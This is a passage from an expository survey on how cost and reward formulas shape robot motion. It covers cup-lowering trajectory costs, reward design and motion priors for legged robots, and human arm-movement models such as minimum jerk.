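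In the one-dimensional example, the abrupt drop is also the only optimum, since each free height has a single best value. The gradual and S-shaped descents tie at 3.3, but neither is optimal. There are many optima once the cup can also move sideways and the formula counts only height. The cup can then cross the table by any route and at any pace that gets it to the goal in time, so the robot's motion may depend on the optimiser's initial guess. The laptop feature also has many optima, but it doesn't favour abrupt motion, because every path that stays outside the sphere scores zero, including many smooth ones.

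An optimal motion can be unique even if it contains a singular arc, where the first-order condition does not determine the control. In Liberzon's two-coordinate example, the condition does not determine the control at any moment, but there is still only one fastest motion.

The distinction matters when an engineer tries to fix a formula. A tiny penalty on path length can determine which route the cup takes across the table, but it won't slow the drop, because a straight descent covers the same distance at any speed.

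## How other formulas for the same wish change the best motion

Adding up heights is only one way to write "keep the cup close to the table" as a formula. An engineer who dislikes the abrupt drop could square the heights, count only the largest, ignore heights below some limit, or penalise fast movement. The example still has a shelf 0.6 metres high and ten time steps.

### Squares and maxima

If the formula adds up squared heights, the penalty for a waypoint at 60 centimetres is four times the penalty for one at 30, rather than twice. The abrupt drop is still the best motion, as it is for any sum of separate penalties that grow with height. Its total penalty is 0.36, against 1.39 for the gradual descent. The S-shaped descent tied with the gradual one under the plain sum, but now has a higher total of 1.58 because it stays near shelf height for longer at the start, and squaring gives those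 heights extra weight.

An engineer might instead care about the worst moment of the motion. Solovey and Halperin (2016), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Bottleneck Pathfinding over Cost Maps*, define the bottleneck cost of a path as the largest penalty at any point on it. For a walk across mountains, with altitude as the penalty, the best route goes over the lowest pass. Every motion of the cup starts on the shelf, at height 0.6, so all motions that never rise above the shelf have a bottleneck cost of 0.6, and the formula can't rank them. If the engineer leaves the fixed starting point out of the maximum, the abrupt drop is again the best motion, because its largest remaining height is 0 and the gradual descent's is 0.54.

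The same difficulty arises when engineers write the wish in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always within 10 centimetres of the table". A program scores a motion by the margin, in metres, by which it meets the requirement, and the margin is negative when the motion falls short. For "always", the standard score is the smallest margin at any time. The shelf is 50 centimetres over the limit, so every motion that starts there scores −0.5 at best. For "eventually within 10 centimetres", the score is the largest margin at any time, which is 0.1 for every motion because they all end on the table.

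Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, criticise the standard score because it depends only on the most critical moment. When a motion breaks an "always" requirement, their alternative score is, apart from a rescaling, the average violation over all time points, counting points that meet the requirement as zero. This does rank the cup's motions, but it favours the abrupt drop, whose average violation is 4.5 centimetres, over the gradual descent, whose average is 21 centimetres.

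Even an approximation that engineers make for computational reasons can decide which motion wins. Many optimisers need a smooth formula, so programmers often replace the maximum with

(1/k) ln(exp(k h₀) + exp(k h₁) + … + exp(k h₁₀)),

which approaches the true maximum as k grows. This expression contains a separate term for each waypoint, and every term increases with height. It therefore breaks the tie in favour of the abrupt drop, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

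| Formula | Abrupt drop | Gradual descent | Late drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared heights | 0.36 | 1.39 | 3.60 |
| Largest height | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Smoothed maximum, k = 10 | 0.602 | 0.679 | 0.830 |
| Sum of heights in excess of 10 cm | 0.50 | 2.34 | 5.00 |

*Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) describes further scores, including one based on shifting the motion in time and one that reflects how early or late the motion meets the requirement. So even a requirement written in formal logic, which is far more exact than English, doesn't determine which score to use.

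### Thresholds

The last row of the table comes from a formula with a threshold, which might suit someone who thinks the mug would survive a fall of 10 centimetres. The penalty at each waypoint is max{0, h − 0.1}, so there is no penalty for heights up to 10 centimetres.

The best score is 0.5, and many motions achieve it. The cup has to fall 50 centimetres in the first step, but it can then take the remaining nine steps to descend the last 10 centimetres. Raising the threshold to 40 centimetres reduces the required first drop to 20 centimetres. It also makes the formula less informative, because a cup that stays at 40 centimetres until the last step now scores as well as one that goes straight to the table. With the threshold at 60 centimetres, every motion that doesn't rise above the shelf scores zero.

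How much freedom a threshold leaves depends on where the motion starts. In the cup study's laptop task, motions began outside the penalised sphere, so participants could choose the route, speed and height as long as the motion stayed outside it. The table feature has no such penalty-free zone above the table.

This may explain why most of the laptop demonstrations fitted the robot's model well. Bobu and colleagues didn't test the explanation, though they could have tested it by placing the laptop next to the cup's starting point. If the cup had started 10 centimetres from the laptop's centre and the sphere had a radius of 30 centimetres, the best motion would have been to dart out of the sphere, and the laptop task might have been as awkward as the table task.

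### A penalty on speed

None of these formulas connects one waypoint with the next. A penalty on speed does, and the simplest version minimises

∫ (λh + ½v²) dt,

where h is the height, v is the speed in metres per step, and λ is the weight on height.

Suppose the program lowers one waypoint by a tiny distance. This saves λ times that distance, but it makes the step before the waypoint longer and the step after it shorter. The speed penalty rises by the difference between the two step lengths, times the same distance. At the optimum, the saving and the extra penalty cancel, so each step must be exactly λ shorter than the one before it, as long as the cup is above the table.

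A cup that slows down at a constant rate traces a parabola on a graph of height against time. From a height H, it reaches the table at time √(2H/λ), if that is before the end of the motion. With λ = 0.048, for example, a cup that starts 60 centimetres above the table descends in steps of 21.6, 16.8, 12, 7.2 and 2.4 centimetres.

| λ | Reaches the table at step | First step | Heights in metres |
|---|---|---|---|
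| 0 | 10 | 6 cm | 0.6, 0.54, 0.48, and so on |
| 0.012 | 10 | 11.4 cm | 0.6, 0.486, 0.384, and so on |
| 0.048 | 5 | 21.6 cm | 0.6, 0.384, 0.216, 0.096, 0.024, 0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 45 cm | 0.6, 0.15, 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 60 cm | 0.6, 0 |

Changing the weight λ alone can now shift the best motion from the gradual descent to the abrupt drop. When λ is below 0.012, the cup lands only at the end of the motion. This limit equals 2H/T², where T is the number of steps, so it falls to 0.003 for a motion of twenty steps. The same weight may therefore make the cup descend over the whole of a short motion but land early in a longer one.

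The best motion also depends on the unit of length. Suppose an engineer gives the sum of heights and the sum of squared speeds a weight of 1 each, which amounts to λ = 0.5. If the program measures in metres, the cup lands at step 2. If it measures in units of ten centimetres, the cup lands at step 5. Switching to the smaller unit multiplies heights by 10 but squared speeds by 100, so the same weights produce a different trade-off.

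Squaring the heights also changes the best motion once there is a speed penalty. If ½λh² replaces λh, the downward pull weakens as the cup nears the table, and the cup never quite lands before the end. With λ = 0.3, it is about 20 centimetres up after two steps and about 4 after five. With plain heights and the same λ, it is on the table by step 2.

### The jolt at the start

The parabolas end gently but start abruptly. With λ = 0.048, the cup goes immediately from rest on the shelf to its highest speed, 0.24 metres per step. The formula allows this because it penalises speed but not sudden changes in speed.

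Engineers can penalise acceleration instead of velocity. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) notes that earlier planners used squared velocities, but uses squared accelerations to make the robot's motion less jerky and its speed more even.

This works only if the cup also has to start and finish at rest. Without that condition, a descent at constant speed gets a perfect smoothness score of zero because it has no acceleration along the way, even though the cup jerks into motion and hits the table at full speed. If the engineer adds the condition and leaves out the penalty on height, the best motion is an S-shaped curve. When the height penalty is included, the cup still starts gently and reaches the table after (72H/λ)^(1/4) steps, if that is before the end.

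The same weight gives a different landing time under each formula. With λ = 0.3, the cup lands after about 3.5 steps instead of 2, and with λ = 0.012, after about 7.7 instead of 10.

Acceleration still jumps at the start of this motion. Penalising jerk and requiring zero acceleration at both ends removes that jump. *cuRoboV2* (Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield, 2026) describes a planner that penalises squared accelerations and requires both speed and acceleration to be zero at the end. Experiments are needed to show which of these measures comes closest to human movement. None of them guarantees a slow descent, because a large enough weight on height can still bring the cup down in two steps, though with a softer start and landing.

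### Summing over distance instead of time

Ratliff, Zucker and Bagnell (2009), in *CHOMP*, address a related fault by using an obstacle cost that doesn't depend on the arm's speed. They point out that if a penalty accumulates over time, a robot incurs a smaller total by moving through a bad region faster. Suppose an arm has to travel half a metre close to an obstacle, where the penalty is 1 per second. At 10 centimetres per second the total is 5, and at 50 it is 1. The optimiser can reduce the total to a fifth without moving the arm any farther from the obstacle.

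Their remedy is to multiply the penalty by the speed:

∫ c(x(t)) · ‖ẋ(t)‖ dt,

where c(x) is the penalty at position x and ‖ẋ‖ is the speed. Speed times time is distance, so the formula now adds up the penalty per metre travelled. In the example, the total is 0.5 at either speed. Kalakrishnan, Chitta and colleagues (2011), in *STOMP*, adopted the same correction for a planner that tries out random variations of a trajectory.

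CHOMP's own penalty also has a threshold. It is zero beyond a chosen clearance ε from an obstacle, and closer than that it grows with the square of the shortfall. With a clearance of 10 centimetres, a point 5 centimetres from an obstacle has a penalty of 0.0125, and a point touching it has a penalty of 0.05. Inside the obstacle, the penalty keeps growing linearly with depth, so the program can work out which way is out.

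Applying the correction to the cup's height gives every straight descent from 0.6 metres the same total penalty, H²/2 = 0.18. This includes the late drop, because a cup waiting on the shelf covers no distance and so accumulates no penalty. The formula no longer favours haste because the timing of the descent no longer affects the total.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the danger. An arm that passes through an obstacle has collided with it no matter how fast it moves, so a faster pass shouldn't earn a better score. But if a mug might slip at any moment, every second at shelf height adds to the risk, and a sum over time captures this. If the mug slips mainly because the robot moves it, a sum over distance makes more sense.

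### The route stays the same

Summing the penalty over distance still favours moving the cup straight down before moving it sideways. Suppose the goal is also one metre to the side. Going down first and then along the table gives a total penalty of 0.18, all from the descent. A straight diagonal is 1.17 metres long at an average height of 0.3 metres, which gives a penalty of 0.35. Going along first and then down gives 0.78.

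Every route has a penalty of at least 0.18, because it has to descend 0.6 metres. Only the right-angled route achieves this minimum, because sideways movement adds to the penalty everywhere except on the table. The best path therefore has the same shape as TrajOpt's motion in the cup study, although the robot could now follow it slowly.

Planners normally combine such a cost with a smoothness term. *Gaussian Process Distance Fields Obstacle and Ground Constraints for Safe Navigation* (2024) defines the objective as half the squared speed plus λ times penalty times speed. For a cup that only has to go down, the penalty term is the same for every motion that never rises. The squared-speed term is smallest at an even pace, so the gradual descent is the best motion for every λ.

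When the formula measures sideways travel, the weight λ matters again. Over ten steps at an even pace, the speed part is 0.068 for the diagonal and 0.128 for the longer, right-angled route by way of the table. The diagonal scores better than the right-angled route only if λ is below about 0.35. The best motion overall is a curve between the two, which bends closer to the right angle as λ grows.

Smoothness and route are separate problems for real robot arms as well. Byravan, Monfort and colleagues (2015), in *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation*, observe that planners such as CHOMP, STOMP and TrajOpt often complete the task smoothly but move very differently from people. They attribute the difference mainly to coarse features, such as the direction from which the arm approaches an object or how it passes between obstacles. Their method therefore learns the rough route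 from demonstrations, then smooths it with an optimiser that penalises squared acceleration.

Other added terms can change the route in ways that are hard to foresee. When Kalakrishnan and colleagues added a penalty on motor torque to one planning problem, their program found two quite different solutions. In one the robot lowered its whole arm, and in the other it folded its elbow. Both took less effort to hold the arm up than the plan without the penalty, which kept the arm outstretched.

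### Numbers that the wish does not contain

Most of these repairs add a number that somebody has to choose: a threshold, a weight on speed or acceleration, or a clearance. MoveIt's *Using CHOMP Planner*, a guide to running CHOMP in a widely used robotics package, lists separate settings for smoothness, obstacles, velocity, acceleration, jerk and clearance. It says that choosing them "requires some intuition", and that the default values work well without obstacles but will probably leave the planner stuck when there are many. The guide also warns that a path through a thin obstacle may score better than a long detour that avoids every collision.

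Recent planners have the same difficulty. *FOCI* (2026), which plans motions through scenes reconstructed from images, adds a jerk cost to an obstacle cost, and its optimiser sometimes produces a smoother motion that collides with an obstacle instead of a rougher one that avoids it. A longer trajectory of the same shape has more jerk under the method's time scaling, so the jerk cost can outweigh the obstacle cost even with the same weights. The paper suggests retuning the weights or keeping the trajectory close to the initial guess.

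One way to avoid such trade-offs is to replace some penalties with hard limits. Sundaralingam and colleagues use constraints to rule out collisions and excessive torque, even when allowing them would make the motion smoother. Their objective still has three weights, for smoothness, length and energy.

The designer must also choose how long the motion takes. Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge that CHOMP considers only trajectories whose duration is fixed in advance. Bobu and colleagues also fixed the total time when they planned motions for their experiments with physical corrections, so the robot moved faster on longer routes. The program couldn't choose the duration by minimising squared speed alone, because doubling the time for any route halves that penalty, so a longer duration would always score better.

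Participants in *LESS is More* heard that the hand should stay low because the mug might slip and break, and this reason helps to choose between formulas. If the mug is equally likely to slip at every moment and the damage grows in proportion to the height of the fall, the sum of heights over time is a fair measure of the expected damage. If the mug survives short falls, a height threshold fits better. If jolts make it slip, the formula needs a penalty on acceleration. But to set the numbers in these formulas, an engineer would have to know the height at which a fall breaks this mug and how much a jolt loosens the robot's grip, and the instruction to keep the hand near the table includes neither.

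## Walking robots: reward formulas and unnatural gaits

In the cup examples, a planner computes the best motion from a formula. Researchers often train legged robots by trial and error instead, using reinforcement learning in a simulator. A program called a policy reads the robot's joint angles, speeds and tilt many times a second and sends each joint a target position. The robot's first movements are close to random, and a training algorithm gradually adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

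A walking robot is usually rewarded for moving forward or matching a commanded speed. The reward doesn't specify posture, arm movements or foot placement, so training produces whichever ones happen to score well.

### Rewarding forward speed

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained a simulated two-legged walker confined to a plane, a simulated four-legged body and a simulated humanoid with 21 motorised joints on courses with hurdles, gaps and walls. All three were rewarded mainly for forward speed and penalised slightly for using torque. The walker also had to keep its torso within a set range of heights and angles. The other two were penalised for straying from the centre of the track, and the humanoid got a constant bonus for every step on which it stayed up. Between them, the bodies learned to jump, crouch and turn, although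 no term rewarded these skills.

The humanoid often moved strangely, with gaits that Heess and colleagues describe as "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory." They suggest that the reward may allow many different motions to score well, or that training may get stuck on a motion that no small change improves. They found signs of both. Runs that differed only in their random starting values produced quite different gaits, sometimes with different final scores and sometimes with similar ones. A few runs on each terrain produced gaits that looked good, so the reward permitted natural walking but didn't reliably lead to it.

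Nobody can compute the best gait for a humanoid to check whether training has found it. An odd gait is therefore weaker evidence against a formula than the cup's abrupt drop.

In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022), Escontrela, Peng and colleagues trained a simulated A1, a small four-legged robot, with a reward only for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. It learned to move by vibrating its legs violently against the ground. It followed the commands very accurately, reaching 1.61 metres per second when told to go at 1.6. But its cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by weight times speed, was between 5 and 14, compared with about 1.4 to 1.5 for the same robot trained with a hand-tuned reward.

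This fits the earlier finding by Seyde and colleagues that policies tend to use extreme forces when the reward depends only on the robot's state. The vibrating robot also exploited errors in the simulator's physics, so its gait might not have scored well in reality. The researchers considered it too violent to try on a real robot.

### Charging for energy

A penalty on energy rules out this kind of waste. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained the A1 with a reward that has only three parts, for following the target speed, saving energy and staying up. Written out, it is

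r = −20|vₓ − v*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04 τ·q̇ + 20v*.

Here v* is the target speed, vₓ and v_y are the forward and sideways speeds, and ω is the turning rate. The product τ·q̇ of motor torques and joint speeds is the total mechanical power. The last term is the bonus for not falling.

A robot that stands still scores zero, because the bonus and the speed penalty cancel. One that moves exactly as commanded scores 20v* minus the energy penalty. If the published energy figures are in joules per metre, that penalty is only about 6% of 20v* at walking speed and 18% at the highest speed tested.

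This was enough to produce recognisable gaits. The robot walked at 0.375 metres per second, moving one foot after another. At 0.9 it trotted on diagonal pairs of legs, and at 1.5 it bounced, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. The real robot used the same gaits. To compare it with animals of other sizes, the researchers calculated the Froude number, which is speed squared divided by the product of gravitational acceleration and hip height. The robot's values for the three gaits were 0.06, 0.32 and 1.11, close to the 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 that they give for sheep at gait transitions.

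Without the energy term, the robot tapped its feet on the ground at high frequency. The energy term wasn't sufficient on its own, though, because the gait also depended on the training terrain. The successful policies had trained on slightly bumpy ground, and when Fu and colleagues made the ground perfectly flat, all ten training runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits. They found that bumps led the robot to lift its feet higher.

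Penalising energy can also create odd gaits. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Early in training they tilted gravity in the simulator, so that flat ground acted like a gentle downhill slope, and penalised the energy the motors put in. They also rewarded any forward speed within a broad range. When they left out this reward, the robot either moved on one leg, far from the commanded speed, or used much more energy to walk.

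### Fourteen terms for a humanoid

Researchers usually fix an unnatural gait by adding penalties to the reward until the gait looks acceptable. The basic reward Choi and colleagues used throughout their study, which has fourteen terms, is a typical result.

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Match with the commanded forward and sideways speed | +1.0 |
| Turning | Match with the commanded turning rate | +1.0 |
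| Staying up | Constant bonus until the attempt ends | +0.15 |
| Wobble | Squared rate at which the body rolls and pitches | −0.05 |
| Tilt | Squared deviation of the body from upright | −1.0 |
| Joint speed | Sum of squares over all joints | −0.001 |
| Joint acceleration | Sum of squares over all joints | −0.00000025 |
| Command changes | Difference between successive commands to the joints | −0.05 |
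| Joint limits | How far joints go past their permitted range | −5.0 |
| Energy | Sum of absolute motor power | −0.00002 |
| Arm posture | Deviation from the default pose | −0.1 |
| Waist posture | Deviation from the default pose | −1.0 |
| Hip posture | Sideways and twisting deviation from the default pose | −1.0 |
| Contacts | Number of body parts other than the ankles that touch something | −1.0 |

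Only the first two terms describe the task. Each gives 1 for a perfect match and falls smoothly as the error grows. An error of half a metre per second reduces the speed reward to 0.37. The next three terms keep the robot upright. The terms for joint speed, joint acceleration and command changes discourage shaking, as smoothness terms do for an arm. The posture terms keep the arms, waist and hips close to a standing pose. The command-change term and the three posture terms count double when the robot is told to stand still, to keep it from moving unnecessarily.

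Posture affects the total reward far more than energy does, but this is hard to see from the weights because the quantities have different units. At 1 metre per second, this robot's motors did about 147 joules of mechanical work per metre, so the energy penalty was about 0.003 per step. Turning one hip joint 6 degrees away from its default pose adds a penalty of about 0.1, over thirty times as much.

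A designer can also miss problems when writing such a list. No term sets a preferred knee angle, and the real robot walked with its knees noticeably more bent than when the researchers added recorded human motion to the training. The arm term presumably helps prevent flailing, but it also penalises the arm swing of ordinary human walking. When the robot began hopping on both feet in response to commands to move slowly backward, Choi and colleagues added a temporary penalty for having both feet off the ground.

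*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes rewards with more than twenty terms as traditional for humanoids. It reports that far fewer terms were enough for two different humanoids to walk robustly over rough ground and withstand pushes. This result is about robustness, though, and a robot can be hard to knock over without walking like a person.

### A reward for resembling recorded motion

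Researchers can give the program examples of natural motion instead of listing everything that makes a gait unnatural. In *AMP*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) developed such a method, called adversarial motion priors, for animated characters. Its inputs are a simulated body, a simple task reward such as one for speed, and recorded movements adapted to that body. The recordings need no labels and don't have to show the task.

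The method trains two neural networks together. One is the policy. The other, the discriminator, learns to tell recorded motion from the policy's motion. Training repeats these steps:

1. The policy moves the simulated body for a batch of attempts, and the program records every pair of consecutive states.
2. For each pair, the program calculates the task reward, r_task.
3. The discriminator receives a description of the same pair: the speed and rotation of the pelvis, the angles and speeds of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body. It outputs a score D.
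4. The program turns this score into a style reward, r_style = max{0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²}.
5. It adds the two rewards: r = w_task · r_task + w_style · r_style. Peng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5.
6. The program trains the discriminator to output 1 for pairs from the recordings and −1 for pairs from the policy.
7. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the combined reward.

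A score of 1 gives the full style reward of 1, a score of 0 gives 0.75, and a score of −1 gives 0. As the policy's motion becomes more lifelike, the discriminator has to find subtler differences, so the style reward changes during training, which can make training unstable. Peng and colleagues found that the most important safeguard was penalizing steep changes in the discriminator's output around recorded motions.

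The discriminator receives only two consecutive moments of motion at a time, with no information about the task or the motor forces. It doesn't compare the motion with any particular recording. A character can therefore combine movements in new ways. One character trained on separate clips of walking and punching learned to walk up to a target and punch it.

The choice of recordings now determines some of the behaviour that the reward weights determined before. Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to move at target speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. With recordings of walking, jogging and running, it scored 0.90 on the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. With recordings of walking alone, it never ran and scored only 0.46.

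A learned reward can also have degenerate solutions. When Peng and colleagues trained a character only to imitate a front flip, it shuffled forwards to avoid falling. In another test, they left speeds out of the discriminator's input, and a character that should have rolled across the ground tended to lie in a fixed pose. With large and varied sets of recordings, the policy may imitate only a few movements and ignore others that would suit the task better.

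Escontrela and colleagues applied the method to a real robot, the A1, using just 4.5 seconds of recorded motion from a German Shepherd. They gave style a weight of 0.65 and the task a weight of 0.35. They compared the result with the speed-only reward and with an existing reward that adds 13 hand-tuned terms.

| Reward | Speed when told 0.4 m/s | Speed when told 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport at 0.4 m/s | Cost of transport at 1.6 m/s |
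|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 0.42 | 1.61 | 14.03 | 5.18 |
| Speed and 13 hand-tuned terms | 0.41 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| Speed and dog style | 0.36 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.12 |

At the four speeds tested, the dog-style policy used 21% to 32% less energy than the hand-tuned one. Its speed errors were about as large on average, but it was always too slow. The researchers suggest that it picked up efficient habits that dogs evolved, including a change of gait at higher speeds. The hand-tuned reward penalised torque but not mechanical power, so the comparison doesn't show whether dog recordings work better than a direct energy penalty like the one Fu and colleagues used.

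### What human likeness costs a humanoid

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior*, compared the two repairs on a simulated humanoid 1.65 metres tall. They trained it using two published methods with hand-designed rewards, SaW and PBRS, each with and without an adversarial motion prior. They also tested their own method, in which a model trained beforehand on human walking predicts the robot's next natural pose, and the robot earns reward for staying close to that pose. The model stays fixed while the robot learns, which avoids the instability of training a policy against a discriminator.

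| Reward | Distance from human motion (lower is better) | Speed-tracking score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SaW | 4.09 | 2.50 |
| SaW with motion prior | 2.71 | 2.31 |
| PBRS | 3.12 | 2.59 |
| PBRS with motion prior | 2.09 | 2.30 |
| Zhang and colleagues, without predicted poses | 2.74 | 2.48 |
| Zhang and colleagues, with predicted poses | 0.93 | 2.45 |

The adversarial prior cut the distance between the robot's joint angles and human motion by about a third, but lowered the speed-tracking score by 8% in one case and 11% in the other. Using predicted poses cut the distance by two thirds and lowered the speed score by only about 1%. The loss in performance may therefore come largely from how the adversarial method trains, rather than from making the motion humanlike.

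The likeness figures need caution because they measure distance from human recordings adapted to the robot, which is close to what the priors train the robot to reduce, and no people rated the gaits. The measures also disagree in places. On one that aligns two motions in time before comparing joint angles, SaW scored about 9% worse with the motion prior.

Choi and colleagues found a larger drop in performance on the G1, even though they gave style a weight of only 0.1. They used 127 recordings of people walking and trained three policies for each reward. At matched speeds, adding the prior to the fourteen-term reward cut the cost of transport by 12%. But the average speed error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 metres per second, and the share of test runs in which the robot failed to make progress rose from 0.02% to 16%. That share varied widely between the three policies. The 12% figure somewhat overstates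 the energy saving because it leaves out runs in which the robot barely moved.

The researchers attribute the speed errors to slower acceleration towards the commanded speed. When they combined the prior with their tilted-gravity training, only 4.6% of runs got stuck and the cost of transport was 19% lower than with the fourteen-term reward alone, but the speed error hardly improved.

The resemblance to human walking was also partly superficial. With the prior, the robot stood straighter and swung its arms more naturally. The ankles' share of the work put in by the ankle, knee and hip motors rose from 5% to 11%. In people, the ankles supply 40% to 50%, though Choi and colleagues point out that this figure includes energy returned by elastic tendons, which the robot doesn't have. The discriminator compares positions and speeds, so a robot can earn a high style reward while distributing the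 work very differently from a person.

Two 2026 papers refine the method. *DAMP* adjusts the balance between task and style rewards during training. *ADP* compares features of the robot's dynamics, instead of its visible movements, with the reference, with the aim of keeping them close even after someone pushes the robot.

### Robots with different bodies

All of this assumes that a robot should move like a person or an animal. Fu and colleagues object that gaits copied from recordings may look realistic without being efficient for the robot using them. Their own robot, trained with an energy penalty and no recordings, came to move like a sheep. This suggests that such a penalty can produce natural gaits when the robot's body is similar enough to an animal's.

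Imitating an animal can increase a robot's energy use when the robot's body is unusual. In *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) trained Husky, a four-legged robot with propellers at its knees so it can also fly. Like Escontrela and colleagues, they used 4.5 seconds of dog motion, but they got the opposite result. On flat ground at 1 metre per second, the cost of transport was 1.63 with the dog-style reward and 1.08 with a hand-crafted one. The dog-style policy also used more energy at the other speeds they tested and on rough ground.

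The body may not be the only reason, because the hand-crafted reward penalised torque and joint acceleration directly, while the dog-style reward combined only speed and style. Wang and colleagues improved both by adding a reward for leg positions that soften impacts with the ground. At 1 metre per second on flat ground, this lowered the dog-style figure to 1.33 and the hand-crafted figure to 0.96.

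Some manufacturers deliberately depart from human movement. CBS News reported that when Boston Dynamics introduced its electric humanoid Atlas in 2024, the company said the robot would move as efficiently as possible "rather than being constrained by a human range of motion". The Robot Report describes a video in which Atlas walks backward with its hip joint turned 180 degrees while its torso rotates to face the next task. According to Boston Dynamics' *training a humanoid robot for hard work*, Atlas's feet are the same shape at front and back because it moves equally well in both directions. A style reward based on human walking would penalise such movements, even where they save time or energy.

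How a gait looks may matter in itself for robots that work around people. CBS News described online reactions to the new Atlas as a mix of admiration and slight fear. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) argues that gait affects whether the public accepts humanoids in homes and workplaces, and proposes an index of how far a robot's gait differs from a person's at various speeds. The index measures differences in movement and forces, so finding out which differences bother people would take a separate experiment.

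## How people move their arms, and what that motion minimises

A motion prior lets a robot copy human movement without anyone having to explain why people move as they do. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to explain arm movements by looking for a quantity that people's motion keeps low. They have found several that fit simple reaches about equally well.

When someone reaches from one point to another across a tabletop, the hand follows a nearly straight path. Its speed rises smoothly to a single peak and falls again, so a graph of speed against time is bell-shaped. On curved paths, the hand slows where the path bends sharply and speeds up where it straightens.

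### Minimum jerk

In 1985, Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan proposed one of the best-known explanations, the minimum-jerk model. In this model, the hand moves from start to goal in the way that minimises total squared jerk, starting and ending with zero speed and zero acceleration. For a cup that moves only up and down, with height h, the total squared jerk is ∫ (d³h/dt³)² dt.

Let H be the height of the shelf, T the duration, and τ the fraction of that time that has passed. The calculus of variations, the mathematics of finding the best curve, shows that the sixth derivative of the best motion must be zero, so h is a polynomial of degree five. The height, speed and acceleration at the start leave h(τ) = H(1 + aτ³ + bτ⁴ + cτ⁵). The same three quantities at the end give three equations:

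1 + a + b + c = 0, 3a + 4b + 5c = 0, 6a + 12b + 20c = 0.

Their only solution is a = −10, b = 15 and c = −6, so

h(τ) = H(1 − 10τ³ + 15τ⁴ − 6τ⁵).

The speed is 30Hτ²(1 − τ)²/T, a symmetrical bell-shaped curve that peaks halfway through at 1.875 times the average. For the 0.6-metre shelf and ten time steps, the formula reproduces the earlier S-shaped descent to within a centimetre.

In *Interpreting the kinematic theory of rapid human movement*, Assila, Braithwaite and colleagues (2026) judge minimum jerk to be the most realistic of the models that penalise a single derivative of position.

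The minimum-jerk model can't explain how long a reach takes. For a reach of length H and duration T, the smallest possible total of squared jerk is 720H²/T⁵, so doubling the duration divides it by 32. If people minimised only jerk, they would move as slowly as they were allowed to.

### Torque, accuracy and energy

Jerk depends only on how the hand moves, so the model predicts the same motion for a light arm and a heavy one. Other researchers have proposed that people minimise quantities that depend on the joints, the muscles or the accuracy of the reach.

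| Cost | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Hand jerk | Squared jerk of the hand |
| Joint smoothness | Squared acceleration or squared jerk of the joint angles |
| Torque | Squared turning force at the joints |
| Torque change | Squared rate at which those turning forces change |
| Mechanical energy | Turning force times joint speed, counted as positive even when the muscles are braking |
| Effort | Squared strength of the signals to the muscles |
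| Geodesic | Length of the path through the joint angles, with more weight on movements that take more kinetic energy |
| Endpoint variance | Scatter of the hand's final position over repeated reaches |

Harris and Wolpert's 1998 endpoint-variance model proposes that people move their arms in a way that minimises variation in where the hand stops. Stronger commands to the muscles are also noisier, so a jerky reach, which needs strong bursts of force, is less likely to end on target. In this model, reaches are smooth because smoothness makes them more accurate. The model also explains why people slow down when they have to be precise.

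Energy seemed a less promising explanation, because many models that minimise a measure of work or force predict speed curves that aren't smooth or bell-shaped. Wong, Cluff and colleagues (2021), in *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements*, suspected that these models left out some of the energy muscles use. The body has to pump calcium to switch a muscle on and off, which takes energy even if the muscle does little mechanical work. The researchers expected this energy use to grow with how quickly muscle force changes.

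To test this, they had ten people swing both arms back and forth at different rates and measured how much oxygen they used. Faster swings normally require more mechanical work, which would have confused the result, so the researchers made the swings smaller as the frequency f increased, with amplitude proportional to f^(−3/2). Force then grows as f^(1/2) and hand speed falls as f^(−1/2), so their product, mechanical power, stays the same.

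As people went from 0.58 to 1.36 swings per second, mechanical power stayed at about 1.2 watts, but their energy use rose from 5.3 to 19.0 watts. Wong and colleagues attribute 6% of the energy use to changes in force at the lowest rate and 74% at the highest. They then used the measured energy use to compute a 30-centimetre reach lasting 0.65 seconds, which had a bell-shaped speed curve. When they added a penalty for time, the model also predicted that longer reaches take more time, roughly as they do in people.

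Smooth movement may therefore save energy as well as improve accuracy. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict almost the same reach. They suggest that accuracy may matter most in fast, precise movements and energy in slower ones.

### Reaching for a bar

Reaches between two marked points are poor evidence for which of these quantities people minimise, because the task already fixes so much of the motion. Minimum jerk, minimum torque change and minimum variance all predict a nearly straight path and a bell-shaped speed curve for a reach across a horizontal surface. Variation from one human reach to the next can easily hide the remaining differences.

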